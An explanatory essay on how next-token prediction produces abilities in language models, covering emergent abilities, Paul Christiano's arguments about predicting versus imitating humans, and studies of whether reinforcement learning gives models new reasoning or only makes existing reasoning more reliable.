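But scoring can't explain every jump. In the experiment with 500 puzzles, the loss itself dropped suddenly, even though any improvement in the probabilities lowers it. Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that models performed at chance on some tasks until their loss on ordinary text fell below a threshold, even on a smooth measure of performance. The models that O'Donoghue and colleagues trained to factor numbers likewise solved nothing until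 they had gone beyond copying and local arithmetic.

Both sides are probably right about different tasks. An ability can improve gradually if learning part of the method already improves predictions, even if a strict test makes the ability seem to appear all at once. A sudden drop in the loss is more likely when the method doesn't help until the system has learned all of it.

So a weaker ability to forecast means giving better odds without being certain of any result, as in the football example.

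A model can also infer an author partially. Identifying one writer among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits of information, while identifying which of eight equally common regions she comes from takes 3. A model with only those 3 bits can't name her, but it can predict her local spelling and vocabulary. A model with a weaker ability to factor succeeds only on small numbers, as O'Donoghue and colleagues' models did.

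For this reason, we can infer little about a model that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated this in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's next move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and chooses at random still wins a third of the time. Christiano concluded that calling such a player's task extremely hard isn't very informative.

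He made the same point about GPT-4. Predicting text perfectly is obviously much harder than being a human, but he thought reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than matching humans at what they do.

### Knowing an answer and giving it

A model may have an ability and not use it, because training rewards accurate predictions of what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose 60% of the entrants in a quiz say that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the rest say Canberra. A predictor does best by giving Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4, for an average loss of 0.97 bits. A predictor that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average loss of about 4 bits.

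Training therefore leads the model to predict the wrong answer on these papers even if it can produce the right one. A good predictor should switch to Canberra when the heading is "Answer key".

The same pressure affects tasks with only one right answer. GPT-4, for example, decoded simple ciphers more often when the hidden message was a likely sentence.

Another commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* used chess to argue that prediction limits a model's ability. A model trained only on human games would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the world's best player, but it would use that understanding to predict human moves, so the chess program Stockfish would easily beat it. Someone replied that the training text could give each game's result before its moves, so that starting with a win for White as the result would prompt the model to produce better moves. That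 should help, but it mostly selects among moves people already make, so the model might still lose to Stockfish by a wide margin.

### Thinking in order to predict people, or by predicting them

People also write down their reasoning, which gives a model another way to use what it has learned. In his reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (8 April 2023), Christiano agreed that such models would become much smarter than people in the limit and would think in very unhuman ways. But he thought the training objective left open the important question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting it.

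He suggested comparing the model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of the words of a person reasoning step by step about what will happen. If the second gives better forecasts, then a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying the steps by which people reach correct conclusions, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

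Christiano thought each way had advantages. Direct prediction can use unspoken knowledge that no person has about news stories, while copied reasoning seemed to him the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

In later studies, base models predicted neuroscience results well without writing any reasoning, while models in forecasting tournaments did better when they wrote more of it. The tournament result doesn't show how much the steps of human reasoning contribute, because those models had further training after pretraining, and even meaningless extra tokens can help a model. A fairer test would compare written reasoning with equally long filler in a base model.

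How far a model can surpass people depends partly on how it reasons. If its best thinking consists of steps that people have written down, it can still do better than they do by making fewer mistakes, taking more steps and combining subjects, but it would have trouble with problems that need a kind of step nobody has written down. A model that predicts people by reasoning in its own way doesn't have that limit.

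It also matters for anyone who wants to check a model's work, since written steps are much easier to inspect than a forward pass.

Christiano expected that the question would matter little for a nearly perfect predictor, which would hardly need the human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world long before any model became that accurate, so researchers would have to answer the question by experiment.

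### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning complicates the question because it might teach a model new reasoning or make the model use reasoning it had already learned from text.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

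1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Many attempts therefore come closer than one to measuring whether the model has an ability at all, since a single attempt mostly measures how reliably the model shows it.

They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and problems with pictures, starting from models that already had some later training. The table gives the share of 821 competition problems that a model with 7 billion parameters solved at different points in its training:

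| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more reliable, but when both versions had many attempts at each problem, the trained model solved slightly fewer problems than the base model. On 30 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, one trained model solved 19, while its base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already reach, and narrows the range of problems it can solve.

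With so many attempts, some right answers must be lucky. Yue and colleagues checked for this by removing AIME problems that were easy to guess, then reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the remaining problems that a model rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid solution in five of its six clear cases, and the trained model in four of its six. The base model's rare successes on most of these problems were therefore not just luck, although the sample is very small.

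The paper's figures support the first conclusion better than the second. The paper tested six reinforcement learning methods. With 256 attempts, three of the resulting models did slightly better than the base model on the 821 problems, and all six did so on an easier set. These differences are small, but they don't fit the claim that base models consistently do better.

A model can, however, gain new reasoning from a stronger one. When developers fine-tuned a model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, it outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was given.

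If a base model already contains most of the reasoning, a better way of sampling should bring it out. *Reasoning with Sampling* tests this with the method described earlier, which favours whole answers that the base model finds likely. The program repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards and tends to keep the new version if the model gives it a higher probability. This produced the following results on 500 mathematics problems:

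| Method, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% |
| Favouring likely whole answers | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% |

Lowering the temperature alone recovers about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the new method recovers 87%. On a programming test, the new method scored 57.3% and the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 53.7%, but that version had trained only on mathematics. The new method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as usual, though later work has reduced this overhead. Guo and colleagues skip stretches of text where the model's predictions are almost certain. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several answers in parallel, and it matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons.

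The method seems to stop working on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried it on AIME problems with a base model of 4 billion parameters. Using the method, the model got 9.6% of the 2024 problems and 13.8% of the 2025 problems right. Always choosing the most likely token gave 16.7% and 13.3%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning got about 23% in both years. The method may be partly responsible for the low scores, since its answers were nearly twice as likely to end without a result.

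To find out what reinforcement learning had changed, Zhang and colleagues generated each solution with the base model but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way raised the score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, a gain equal to 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

Some of this came from a single word, "Alright". The trained model usually began with it, and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Other simple rules lowered the score. For example, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" after certain formulas reduced its score to 4.5%. The base model could do most of the writing, but it needed help choosing certain words and when to use them.

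A larger run tested whether the combination could solve more problems than either model alone:

| Model | One attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| With reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the trained one after 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination does better than the trained model, so the trained model's choices help solve more problems than it solves alone. However, the combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Some of the successes may also be lucky guesses, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

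Training can narrow the range of problems a model solves because it depends on which attempts the model happens to make. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of failing all eight of its practice attempts, in which case training has no correct solution to reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the model can then settle on a wrong approach before it finds the right one, and predicts that most of the problems the model stops solving will be ones it rarely solved before. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly points out that standard training has nothing to learn from on the problems that most need new reasoning.

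*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' interpretation more directly. The paper tracked individual problems during training and found that some the model couldn't solve at first became solvable within 256 attempts. The total didn't rise as much because the model could no longer solve some other problems, so the total can fall even when the model has learned something new. A model trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed solved more problems than the base model on two difficult benchmarks.

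Part of the disagreement is about what should count as new. If a base model gets each step of a 100-step solution right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the solution even once in 256 attempts is about 0.7%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it succeeds in 37% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities in this way, by improving steps the model could already take until it can complete solutions that nobody could have obtained from it in practice before.

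*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of a model's outputs but not how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. This supports the view that the underlying knowledge comes from predicting text, though the finding covers only knowledge of arithmetic errors.

Developers of the leading 2026 models may have used far more reinforcement learning than these experiments did. When a solution takes 100 steps, small improvements in each step are enough to make a practically impossible solution likely, so longer training could matter much more for a research proof than for a competition problem.
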